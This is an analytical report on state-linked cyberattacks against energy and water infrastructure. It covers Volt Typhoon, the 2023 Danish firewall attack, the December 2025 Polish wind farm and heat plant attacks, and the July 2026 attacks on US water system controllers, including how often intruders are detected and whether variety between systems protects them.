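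Salt Typhoon's known purpose in the phone networks was espionage, but the same access might also help it disrupt service. Phone service runs on computers, so the systems worth spying on may be close to the ones that keep the service running. At a waterworks, by contrast, an intruder has to get from the office network to the pumps. Still, Salt Typhoon has shown only that it can read traffic, and shutting down a national network is a very different task.

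In August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized two hacking platforms belonging to QTFY, another Chinese group, which works for a company in Nanjing. QTFY's victims include NASA, the Federal Reserve, the Department of Energy and the US Senate. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reports that in December, officials suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool to break into systems at the CIA and FBI.

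If one government can direct all these groups, its total access is much wider than Volt Typhoon's alone. There is some evidence that they cooperate. Dragos says a team it calls Sylvanite breaks into utilities and hands the access to Volt Typhoon. But nobody outside China knows whether the government could get all of them to act on the same day.

### How long intruders usually last

Most intruders don't stay hidden for nearly as long as Volt Typhoon did. In the cases the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time, from an intruder's entry to its discovery, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

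That figure mixes very different crimes. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, which brings the median down. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders using one kind of malware went undetected for almost 400. Many organisations keep their network records for only 90 days, so by the time they discover a spy, they often can't tell how the spy got in or what else the spy reached.

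Dwell-time figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions. If Lee is right that some compromised sites will never be found, their intrusions will never be counted, however long they last. The published medians are therefore best read as minimums for a careful state group.

Victims are getting better at finding intruders themselves. In 2025 they were the first to spot the evidence in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. Almost half still learned of the intrusion from someone else, as Littleton did. Mandiant's figures cover clients who pay for investigations, and they are probably better equipped than a typical small utility, which might never notice an intrusion.

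### How much of OT anyone is watching

Control networks get much less monitoring than office networks, but it's hard to say how much less. Dragos alone has published several different answers:

- Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring.
- Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) says that 30% of OT networks have visibility, meaning that someone can see what is happening on them.
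- *Launched* says that 46% of the firm's assessments found adequate monitoring.

Part of the gap probably comes from the sample, since an organisation that pays for a security assessment is likely to care more about security than the average waterworks. The words "meaningful" and "adequate" also leave a lot of room for judgement, and Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, gains if people think there is too little of it.

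Surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, give somewhat higher numbers. In its 2025 survey, 49% of organisations had detection designed for OT, according to an infographic by Dragos (2025). But *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* reports that only 12.6% said they could see every stage of an attack on their control systems. About half of the incidents were found within 24 hours, but respondents can only report the incidents they know about.

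The 2026 SANS survey suggests that things are getting worse. A third of organisations reported an incident (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*), and the yearly increase was the largest SANS has recorded. Detection also became slower (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Slower detection is the clearer sign of decline, because better monitoring would also tend to raise the number of reported incidents.

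Even by the highest of these estimates, about half of control networks lack proper monitoring. Operators who do monitor their networks may still miss an intruder. Volt Typhoon mostly uses software already on its victims' computers, so its activity looks like ordinary administration. When Dragos's testers tried the same general approach on clients, 56% of tests succeeded without setting off an alert. The firm also found that 82% of organisations had no clear rule for when odd equipment behaviour should prompt a search for hackers.

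### The arithmetic of staying hidden

If sites detect intruders independently of one another, each additional victim makes it more likely that someone will notice. Suppose, as an invented example, that each site has a 5% chance of spotting the intruder before the day of the attack. The chance that none of 30 sites notices is then 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. For 100 sites it is about 0.6%.

Holding sites for longer raises the risk of discovery, just as adding sites does. If each site has a 5% chance of being discovered each year, an attacker who holds 30 sites for five years has only about a 0.05% chance of going unnoticed at all of them. On these assumptions, an attacker could not expect to keep a hundred networks ready for years.

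Volt Typhoon's record suggests that the assumptions are too favorable to defenders. An intruder would have a 50% chance of staying hidden at all 200 independent sites only if each site's chance of noticing were about 0.35%. Discovery may be that unlikely at a small utility. But the sites also probably weren't independent, because the group behaved similarly everywhere and many victims had the same gaps in their monitoring.

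Now suppose the intrusion has an even chance of being invisible at every site, perhaps because the usual security products can't recognise it. Otherwise, each site has a 10% chance of noticing it. The average chance per site is still 5%, but the chance that all 30 sites miss the intruder is now about 52%. With 100 sites it is still 50%, so the extra 70 sites add almost no protection. The absence of alerts also becomes almost no evidence of safety. If there is an intruder and none of the 30 sites has noticed it, there is a 96% chance that none of them could have.

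Failure to share warnings has a similar effect. According to Maschmeyer, all the companies affected by the 2015 blackout in Ukraine had found the intruders beforehand, but none had reported them. If each site has an independent 5% chance of noticing an intruder, but only one discovery in five reaches anyone else, the chance that a given site will notice and alert others is 1%.

| Assumption | Chance of no shared warning, 30 sites | Chance of no shared warning, 100 sites |
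|---|---|---|
| Each site has an independent 5% chance of noticing, and always tells the others | 21% | 0.6% |
| Even chance that the intrusion is invisible everywhere; otherwise 10% per site, always shared | 52% | 50% |
| Each site has an independent 5% chance of noticing, but shares only one discovery in five | 74% | 37% |

The similarity between victims can also work against the attacker. Once someone recognises an intruder's habits in one network, they can look for them in others, which may be how the FBI came to have a list of about 200. It helps to monitor many networks together, as a telecommunications company can, or as Danish energy companies do with a shared set of sensors. Against a group like Volt Typhoon, a few observers with this broad a view may help more than slightly better monitoring at every site.

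A warning helps only if it reaches the victims and they can act on it. Volt Typhoon kept its access in Littleton for roughly seven months after the Five Eyes exposed the group.

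## Can many energy sites be attacked on the same day?

Two European campaigns are better evidence than Volt Typhoon of whether one actor can attack many energy sites on the same day, because Volt Typhoon shows only that one actor can keep access to many networks. In May 2023, hackers broke into 11 Danish energy companies in one day, and on 29 December 2025, hackers damaged equipment at more than 30 Polish energy sites. No customers in either country were reported to have lost power or heat, though the reasons differed.

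### Denmark, May 2023

Denmark gets its energy from many small companies. They and other infrastructure operators fund SektorCERT, a non-profit that monitors its members' internet traffic for signs of attack. It has about 300 members. Its network has 270 sensors, according to Help Net Security's *Danish energy sector hit by a wave of coordinated cyberattacks*.

Many of the members used firewalls made by Zyxel. A firewall filters the traffic between a network and the internet, and SektorCERT said these were often the only protection for the control systems. Zyxel announced a serious flaw in them, along with a fix, on 25 April, and on 1 May SektorCERT urged its members to install the fix. On 11 May attackers used the flaw against 16 energy companies at the same time and took control of the firewall at 11, according to Industrial Cyber's *SektorCERT reports cyber attack against Danish critical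 infrastructure*. The other five attempts failed, possibly because of a mistake in the attackers' messages.

The attackers used their access only to collect settings and user names, apparently to plan their next step. SektorCERT's staff worked through the evening and night with the companies and their suppliers, and secured all 11.

SektorCERT pointed out that attacking every target at once helps the attacker because the first victim has no time to warn the others. This would work even against companies that readily share warnings. The timing helped the attackers less in Denmark because one team could already see the traffic of many companies and didn't have to wait for any of them to notice and report an attack.

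*Clearing the Fog of War* (2024), a re-analysis by the security firm Forescout, makes a good case that the 22 breached companies SektorCERT counted were not all victims of one coordinated attack, although news reports often treat them that way. From 22 May, hackers used hijacked firewalls at some Danish companies to attack targets in Hong Kong and North America, which is typical of criminals who collect devices for that purpose. Between 24 and 26 May, Forescout also recorded 12 very similar attacks on decoy devices it keeps online to attract hackers. It concludes that the later Danish victims were probably hit by a mass campaign unrelated to the attack of 11 May.

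The best estimate of how many Danish companies one actor hit at once is therefore 11, or less than 4% of SektorCERT's members. The attack may also have been less precise than it looked. SektorCERT found it striking that the attackers hit only vulnerable firewalls, since no public service listed which firewalls were vulnerable. Forescout suggests that the attackers listed likely Zyxel firewalls and assumed all of them were vulnerable. In that case, some attempts would have reached patched firewalls, and SektorCERT did not say whether it had ruled that out.

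There is little evidence about who the attackers were. SektorCERT saw traffic to an internet address that Sandworm had once used, but said it could neither confirm nor deny the group's involvement. Forescout calls the connection "very thin", because criminals had used the same address.

Customers kept their power mainly because the attackers of 11 May had got little further than the firewalls when SektorCERT shut them out. SektorCERT says that only this quick response saved the infrastructure. That is hard to check, because nobody knows what the attackers planned to do next, and attackers in Ukraine took months to go from first gaining access to causing a blackout.

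The later attacks had some effect on operations. Operators could no longer monitor three remote locations and had to run them manually, according to The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May*. Several companies also went into "island mode", but press accounts differ on what this means. CircleID's *Denmark Encounters Largest Cyber Attack on Its Critical Infrastructure to Date* (2023) describes it as disconnecting from the internet, while Help Net Security describes it as disconnecting from the national electricity network. The first meaning is more likely, because disconnecting from the internet is the obvious response to a hijacked firewall, and a small company might struggle to supply its customers without the grid.

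### Why the Polish wind and solar farms kept generating

On a single day, attackers in Poland tried to destroy equipment and data at a combined heat and power plant, a manufacturing company, and at least 30 wind and solar farms. The plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers, and the attacks came during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, compares the attacks to arson.

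These wind and solar farms feed electricity into the grid through small unstaffed substations. At each substation, a remote terminal unit (RTU) reports on the site to the regional grid company and relays the company's commands. The attackers disabled these RTUs, the converters that carried their signals and some of the computers that displayed the state of the substation. Some of the damage was irreparable, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

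They could do so because an RTU carries information and commands but doesn't produce electricity. Turbines and solar equipment have their own local controls, like the well pump in Braham, and a closed switch at the substation stays closed until something opens it. MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, notes that operators can lose sight of a process without the process itself changing.

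The attackers might have been able to do more damage. CERT Polska thinks they had enough access to put generation at risk, which would amount to control access. But wrecking the RTUs also removed a way to send commands to the substations. At two sites the attackers also disabled protective relays, the type of device that the 2016 malware in Kyiv had tried to disable. This presumably left equipment there more exposed to electrical faults, although no resulting damage has been publicly reported.

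CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid during that period. ThaiCERT puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of the national total, which is comparable to one large power station. The same loss could be more serious if the grid were already under strain. Losing remote control would also matter more if the grid company urgently needed the farms to reduce their output, since it would have to send people to each site.

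The attackers do not seem to have moved from the farms into the grid companies' control rooms. Polish grid companies typically require farms to communicate with them over a simple serial link instead of an ordinary network connection, which CERT Polska says makes such a move less likely. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers did reach grid companies' control rooms, and they caused a blackout by switching off about as many sites as were hit in Poland.

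### What stopped the attack at the large plant

At the large heat and power plant, the attackers targeted computers instead of machinery. They used administrator rights over the plant's network to launch a wiper, a program that destroys files. Antivirus software failed to recognise it, but other security software, which monitors how programs behave, had placed decoy files on the machines. When the wiper began to alter the decoys, this software blocked it, halting the destruction on more than 100 machines where the wiper was already running.

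The attackers changed their wiper and tried again the same day. The security firm ESET, whose product was on the machines, found three versions of the wiper and believes all of them probably failed. The attackers also tried to overwrite server disks directly, and CERT Polska found traces of permanent damage to data on one server.

It is unclear how close the attacks came to stopping the plant's heat supply. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that Prime Minister Donald Tusk credited the country's defences with keeping the heat on for nearly 500,000 people. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

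The technical evidence gives less reason for alarm about electricity. Losing the farms would not have destabilised the grid, and ESET found nothing in the wiper designed to operate industrial equipment. There was more reason for concern about heat, because the intruders had shown a clear interest in the plant's SCADA computers. If they had wiped those, staff might have had to run the plant by hand or shut it down.

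### The plant missing from the January report

The Polish campaign is known to have interrupted a physical process at only one site, a smaller heat and power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. At around 7 a.m. its steam turbine stopped, along with the system that treated water for the plant's own use. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, explains that the attackers had stopped the controllers and locked the staff out of them.

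At about 7:30, the staff began wiping the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The intruders remained in the network until about 10:10. CERT Polska describes the outage as short but does not give its length. No customers lost heat or electricity.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant's staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. The staff reported the stoppage only for information, but CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the attacks elsewhere. It took more than three months to work out what had happened, partly because the intruders had wrecked the device they came in through and the staff's repairs had erased the controllers' logs. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the intruders' route only because one router ran older software that kept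 its logs when the attackers reset it. The intruders had reached the plant from a wind farm, through a grid company's private mobile network.

The January report's count of victims was therefore too low, and it left out the site with the most serious physical effect. The government knew more than the report contained, since Tusk had spoken that same month of attacks on two heat and power plants. But CERT Polska was suspicious because of the other attacks. If the smaller plant had been the only target, its stoppage might well have been recorded as a contractor's error, and there may be similar cases in other countries that nobody has investigated.

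### How long the intruders had been inside

| Site | First known activity | Damage | Supply to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | 8 December at some, 21 days before the attack | Loss of remote monitoring and control; some equipment beyond repair | Generation continued |
| Large heat and power plant | March to May 2025, about 7 to 10 months before | Some server data; wiper blocked on more than 100 machines | No interruption |
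| Smaller heat and power plant | 18 December, 11 days before | Turbine and water treatment stopped for a short time | No interruption |
| Manufacturer | — | Attempted destruction of files; extent — | — |

The attackers may have entered the farms earlier than the date given, because they reset the firewalls there and erased most of the evidence of when they first got in. On Christmas Day, they explored the networks of every farm with one make of RTU, and they also connected to controllers at the smaller plant. Plants and farms were presumably short of staff that day, but CERT Polska does not say whether the attackers chose it for that reason.

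Intruders were active at the large plant in two separate periods, one from March to July and the other late in the year. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible for both, but it thinks this is likely because the earlier intruders studied the industrial systems, stole a database of passwords, and then apparently did nothing more for months. The plant's security software detected a likely attempt to steal passwords during the earlier period. CERT Polska does not describe how the plant responded, but intruders got back in later that year.

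The attackers may have built the wiper only three days before they used it. Its date stamp is 26 December, though CERT Polska warns that such dates are easy to forge. If the date is genuine, gaining access took the attackers longer than building the wiper.

### FSB or GRU?

Investigators agree that the attackers were linked to Russia but disagree about which agency they worked for. CERT Polska traced the hijacked servers and routers behind the attacks to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The FBI had connected this group to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), according to Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency*. The group had spied on energy companies before but was not known to have destroyed anything.

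ESET and Dragos pointed instead to Sandworm, a GRU group. ESET (2026) did so with medium confidence, because the wiper resembled Sandworm's earlier ones. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to Electrum, Dragos' name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska also compared the wiper with Sandworm's older ones but found the resemblance too slight to establish who was responsible.

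Both sides could be right, because they relied on different evidence. CERT Polska traced how the attackers got into the networks, whereas ESET could not see this and attributed only the wiper. ESET said another group might have prepared the attack and handed the access to Sandworm, as it had seen happen in Ukraine in 2025.

In July 2026 Britain and the European Union formally blamed the FSB's Center 16, and the Polish government welcomed the EU's position in its *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026). The Kremlin denies carrying out cyberattacks. The FSB is now the more likely culprit, but the GRU may have helped. If the two agencies shared the work, the campaign is weaker evidence of what a single team could do, though it would still show what one government can do.

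### How different were the targets?

The attackers in the Polish case hit at least 33 sites, but the farms among them were very similar. Every affected farm had a Fortinet firewall and the same type of signal converter, and most had the same make of RTU. CERT Polska says companies in the industry often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so a single stolen password could have opened many of them. The attackers needed only a few methods for all 30 farms, and they automated at least part of the work.

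Small differences between farms protected some equipment. The attackers knew the usual password for one type of operator's computer. Where a farm had set a different password, they tried to guess it, failed and left the machine undamaged.

The intruders had to prepare separately for the heat and power plants. Their months of exploration at the large plant had little to do with the wind farms, and the wiper attack there depended on control of that organisation's network. At the smaller plant, they spent days studying the controllers, which differed from those at the farms. They still failed to connect to some of the motor drives, probably because their reconnaissance was incomplete, according to CERT Polska. They did reuse one method from the farms to disable communications equipment from the same manufacturer.

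The attackers seem to have chosen the manufacturer opportunistically. They entered through a Fortinet device whose settings had already appeared on a criminal forum. They used a different wiper there, which ran more slowly than its developers apparently intended. CERT Polska believes a language model wrote most of it.

Attacking the 33 sites therefore took roughly four separate jobs, one of which the attackers repeated about 30 times. The repeated job covered almost all of the sites but didn't stop any generation. The only known stoppage was at a plant where the attackers had spent 11 days. This fits the trade-off Maschmeyer describes between the number of targets and control over each one.

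Dragos thinks access like that at the farms could lead to real operational effects if attackers learned more about each site's configuration or reached many more sites at once. Learning more about each site would use up much of the time they had saved by repeating the same attack. Reaching more sites of the same kind would take far less work, and Dragos notes that countries are building these small, standardised power sources in growing numbers, often with little money for security. An attacker who can disable one may be able to disable hundreds, although each matters less to the grid than a large power station.

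## How were more than a hundred American water systems attacked in one month?

Seven months after the attack on Poland's wind and solar farms, hackers used a similar approach against small American water systems, finding a method that worked at one site and repeating it at many others. They targeted more sites than the attackers in Poland had, but most of the known effects were brief.

### Two warnings

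The United States and Iran had been at war since 28 February 2026. Joe Slowik, who had earlier analysed the Kyiv malware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that intrusions at American water and energy systems began shortly afterwards. On 7 April, the FBI, CISA and other agencies publicly warned in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that hackers affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs since at least March, in local government as well as in water and energy. In a few cases this interrupted the victims' operations and cost them money.

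On 22 July, four days before the attacks in Minnesota, the agencies updated the warning to cover controllers from three manufacturers instead of one. They also described a more dangerous kind of tampering. At one site, the intruders had overridden the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Some of the changes the agencies found had disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. Staff can run a stopped pump by hand, but they have no reason to intervene if everything on the screen looks normal.

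Both versions urged operators to take their controllers off the internet. More than a hundred water systems evidently still had equipment there in July.

### Targeted, entered or disrupted?

The attackers struck more than 30 Minnesota water systems on 26 and 27 July. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the FBI and Environmental Protection Agency's public notice *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). In early August, sources for CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* put the number of states at a dozen or more. CISA gave the first national count of systems in late August. It said more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems were targeted during July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July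 Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

These figures measure different things, since attackers can target a system without entering it, or enter it without disrupting anything.

| Count | Source | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 systems in Minnesota | State IT agency | Malicious activity confirmed, so probably entered; some disrupted |
| Utilities in at least 7 states | FBI and EPA | Incidents reported; some disrupted |
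| Systems in at least 12 states | CBS News | Attacks reported |
| More than 100 systems in July | CISA | Targeted; number entered or disrupted — |

CISA's total is therefore an upper limit on the number of systems it knew attackers had entered that month, and the true figure could be much lower. The total also covers all of July, so it does not show that anyone attacked a hundred systems at once. The best evidence of near-simultaneous attacks is the two days in Minnesota and the reports the FBI received from other states that week.

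A hundred systems is also only about one in 1,500 of the country's 152,000 public water systems. The comparison is approximate because CISA counted wastewater systems too.

### What happened in the towns

On the Monday morning, a water operator in Braham found that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. Stengle and Tucker reported that the attackers had shut down the controls for both the well and the plant, so the town had only the water already in its tower. The town asked residents to use less while staff looked for the cause.

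Accounts of the recovery differ. The mayor said staff had isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within about 90 minutes. McLaughlin writes that the recovery took a couple of hours and that workers got the water flowing by taking manual control of the pump. Stengle and Tucker report that the request to save water lasted a few hours. These times may refer to different parts of the same morning.

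Braham's staff concluded that hackers were responsible after learning that at least four other Minnesota communities had been affected. The staff of the smaller Polish heat plant, by contrast, had blamed a contractor. Attacking all the targets at once makes an attack much easier to recognise, since equipment in five towns is unlikely to fail on the same morning by chance, though it may also leave no time for warnings, as SektorCERT pointed out.

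In Plymouth, Minnesota, the attackers took offline several controllers that tracked water levels, pressure, pumps and alarms. Communications were back by Tuesday afternoon. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, declared a brief state of emergency. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pumping station failed in the middle of the night and officials briefly advised residents to boil their water. McLaughlin also mentions outages in New Jersey and Michigan.

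The FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and lost pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell people to boil their water even if nobody has tampered with the treatment process.

According to SecureWorld, CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. But in a bulletin sent out on 30 July, CISA (2026) said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". Both statements could be true if "significant" means that many people lost their water for a long time. Several of the attacks caused disruptions in the ordinary sense, but none of the published accounts describes a lasting outage.

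### How the utilities coped

Stored water gave Braham time to make repairs, and people who knew how to run the equipment by hand kept Plymouth's system working. The FBI and EPA say that how badly each victim was affected depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation and whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it.

The attackers had locked some operators out by changing the controllers' passwords. The manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, published instructions for regaining access, and CISA advised utilities to keep clean copies of their controllers' programs.

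Warnings also spread quickly, at least among utilities that belonged to organisations that share information about threats. One of these, WaterISAC, held a call for its 400 or so members, who are only a small fraction of the country's water utilities. The EPA followed with a public webinar.

### Why one method worked in so many places

The attackers most often targeted PLCs connected directly to a cellular modem, which links them to the internet over the mobile phone network. A utility's wells, towers and pumping stations may be miles apart, and a modem lets staff check on them without driving to each one. Unless the utility restricts who can connect, a stranger may be able to reach the PLC too. Some of the devices still had their factory passwords, according to McLaughlin.

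A modem like this can let attackers bypass a utility's other defences. A firewall between the billing office and the plant does not protect a pump that has its own internet connection. In Ukraine, attackers spent months getting from office networks to control systems, but these attackers could skip the office network.

CISA said the attackers were targeting water utilities of all sizes. It urged even utilities with mature security to check for unrecorded modems that a supplier or contractor might have installed.

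Those contractors may also help explain the breadth of the attacks. Small utilities often hire an outside firm to set up their controls, and a firm with a workable design has good reason to reuse it for other customers. The FBI and EPA noticed that several victims had similar network setups provided by third parties, which they said could let attackers "multiply successes". The agencies did not report that this had happened, name any contractor, or say how many customers were affected.

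If CISA's total includes the 30 or so systems in Minnesota, that state accounts for up to 30% of it. A shared contractor could explain why Minnesota had so many victims, but the state may just have looked harder or been more willing to publish what it found. Officials in other states told McLaughlin they still had a lot of work to do to see what was happening in local systems.

The victims also used similar equipment. In the July wave, the FBI had seen attacks on only two related Rockwell controller models. An August advisory on AI-generated attack scripts concerns Siemens controllers, so it is not evidence that AI was involved in July.

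### Eighteen months of preparation

The attacks needed little work at each site, but the hackers had probably done a lot of preparation. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, traces a sustained campaign against exposed control systems in the United States and Britain. IntelFusions' summary of that research, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), says that the hackers spent 18 months assembling rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software, so they needed no malware of their own.

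That is about as long as Maschmeyer's estimate for the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, where much of the work went into learning how three particular companies operated. The attackers of the American water systems, by contrast, could use the servers against any exposed controller of the right type, so adding another town took little extra work. But they could not use the servers to learn how each town's water system worked, which is probably one reason why most of the known effects were so crude. Some may have been less crude, since at least one organisation found altered controller programs at several of its sites.

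### The theft from Micro-Comm

A theft from a supplier could give attackers some of the knowledge they lacked. In late August, hackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, which supplies control equipment to water utilities, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. A ransomware group called Barracuda claimed responsibility and said it wanted money and did not work for a government. There is no sign that the theft was connected to the July attacks.

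Denis Calderone, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said the stolen material included product diagrams and individual customers' configurations. If he is right, an attacker could learn a lot about many utilities from a single source, without first breaking into each of them. The files would not give the attacker a way in. Utilities cannot take leaked files offline as they can an exposed modem, but the files will become less useful as utilities change their systems.

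### A British generator

Hackers linked to Iran reportedly took a small British power generator offline for four days in July. The Sunday Telegraph broke the story on 23 August, and the Financial Times also reported it. If the reports are accurate, they are the best public sign that the summer's attacks reached a second country and a second sector.

The government has confirmed much less than some headlines suggest. The official statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive mentions only "an incident impacting a small-scale energy generator", although the publication reported that officials had confirmed a four-day shutdown linked to Iran. Michael Shanks, the energy minister, would not discuss who was responsible, when it happened or where, according to The Jerusalem Post. He called the generator "tiny" and said that "nobody lost power". Officials have not said whether the attackers tampered with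 its controllers.

It is unclear how the authorities learned of the incident. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* repeats the Telegraph's claim that someone reported it to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. But The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) says the centre is understood to have received no outage reports from regulated power station operators. Perhaps the generator is too small to be regulated.

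A group calling itself APT Iran denied that Iran had targeted Britain. The denial is weak evidence, because the American agencies list APT Iran as another name for CyberAv3ngers, the group that Unit 42 blames for attacks on British water and energy organisations. Unit 42's research makes the Iranian link more plausible but does not tie the group to this generator.

It is misleading to compare the four days with the power cuts in Ukraine, which were all far shorter. Engineers there had to hurry because they were restoring electricity to whole cities and regions, whereas the owner of a tiny generator that nobody depends on can take its time.

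### Was it Iran?

The case against Iran has strengthened since August, mostly because of work outside government. The agencies had blamed Iranian-affiliated hackers for the spring attacks, but the FBI and EPA named no country in their July notice. Slowik attributed the July attacks to the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. In *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Musheno (2026) also treats them as Iranian and says they were "months in the making".

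On 30 November, Unit 42 connected the wider campaign to CyberAv3ngers. The American agencies say this group is affiliated with the same Iranian command, and they blame it for a 2023 campaign that compromised at least 75 devices. Unit 42 seems to have given a fuller account of a known campaign rather than discovered a new one, because the activity that IntelFusions dates took place before July. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, probably misreads the findings by describing them as a new campaign by the hackers behind the earlier water attacks.

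Iran was very likely responsible for much of the July attacks, but it is less certain that a single team carried out all of them. In 2023 the group put anti-Israel messages on the screens of a waterworks in Pennsylvania, but by mid-August 2026 neither it nor the Iranian government had claimed the July attacks. The method was also simple enough for others to copy.

### Was the breadth unprecedented?

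Rob Lee of Dragos could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. CISA's count can't be used to check this because it covers targeted systems, and nobody has published the number disrupted. The loss of remote control at the Polish wind and solar farms was arguably an operational effect too. Lee's firm studied that attack, so he presumably believes that more targets suffered such effects in July.

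His other claim, that there were victims outside the water sector, has support beyond McLaughlin's account. The agencies had already found disrupted controllers in energy and local government, and Slowik also described disruptions in several sectors. But those cases were spread over the months from March, so they do not show that several sectors were disrupted on the same day in July.

The July attacks were easy to notice, because an operator who is locked out of a controller soon knows something is wrong. The disabled alarms that the agencies described four days before the Minnesota attacks are more worrying. If attackers made hidden changes like these at a hundred waterworks, they could do serious harm before anyone thought of switching to manual operation. But they would have to understand what counts as unsafe at each plant, and the FBI has described this kind of tampering in detail at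 only one.

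## Does variety between systems protect them?

The July attackers could try one method on more than a hundred American water systems because so many had similar equipment with the same weakness. People usually expect a whole country's infrastructure to be much harder to attack because its systems vary. Someone who has learned how one waterworks operates may know little about the next one, and nothing about a railway. This argument holds only to the extent that the systems really differ, and organisations with almost nothing else in common often use the same piece of technology.

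### What variety costs an attacker

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much variety could matter. Suppose learning to attack one system design takes 6 units of work, and attacking each site takes another 0.5. An attacker who wants to hit 100 sites needs 50 units for the sites, plus 6 for each different design among them.

| Designs among 100 sites | Learning the designs | Attacking the sites | Total |
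|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| 20 | 120 | 50 | 170 |
| 100 | 600 | 50 | 650 |

A hundred different sites take almost twelve times as much work as a hundred identical ones. The 33 Polish sites, which required about four separate jobs, would have taken roughly 40 units of work on this scale, compared with about 215 if every site had been different.

If better tools halve both the work of learning a design and the work of attacking each site, the totals fall to 28, 85 and 325, and the ratios between them stay the same. The attacker still gains, because 100 units of work would be enough to hit 30 completely different sites instead of 15. The ratios change only if one kind of work falls faster than the other. If learning a design took 1 unit instead of 6 and the work per site stayed at 0.5, a hundred different sites would take only about three times as much work as a hundred identical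 ones.

The number of designs can also make a sector look safer than it is, because attackers can target the common ones. If 60 of the 100 sites use the same design, an attacker can compromise those 60 for 36 units and ignore the rest.

Rob Lee of Dragos believes industrial sites used to be close to the bottom row of the table. He told a US Senate committee in *Addressing Cybersecurity Risks* (Lee, 2023) that as recently as 2018 even two facilities in the same industry had little in common, which made it hard to build an attack that would work at both. Operators have since moved to common software, network protocols and site designs. Lee thinks they had good reasons, because running many different systems was expensive and made it harder to train staff, but the change also made attacks easier to repeat. Zetter (2025), a journalist who wrote a book on Stuxnet, makes much the same point about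 standardisation in *Fully Operational*, her testimony to a US House subcommittee.

### Two hijacked updates

NotPetya, the self-spreading program that Sandworm released in 2017, got into Ukrainian organisations through the accounting software M.E.Doc. According to an account republished by ISSP, a Ukrainian security firm, the attackers took over the software maker's update servers, which gave them a way into thousands of computers. NotPetya then spread automatically from those computers, so the attackers had little control over where it went beyond choosing where it started.

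Maersk, a Danish company that handled one in seven of the world's shipping containers, was one of NotPetya's largest victims outside Ukraine. Deloitte, which helped with the repairs, reports in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that NotPetya infected more than 60,000 of Maersk's PCs across more than 120 countries.

Figures for Maersk's recovery range from five days to five weeks. Smith (2017), in *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*, reported that Maersk reopened its key applications after five days. According to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, Maersk's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Deloitte puts the complete rebuild at five weeks. These figures could all be right, since they describe different stages of the work.

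Maersk's chairman said that the company worked almost without IT in the meantime and that its volume fell by only 20%, CIO Dive reported. Shipping can evidently continue without most of the company's computers, but hospitals or banks might not cope as well. Columbia SIPA's *NotPetya* (2022), a teaching case on the attack, stresses segmentation and a good plan for recovering data, both of which would help whatever software a company uses.

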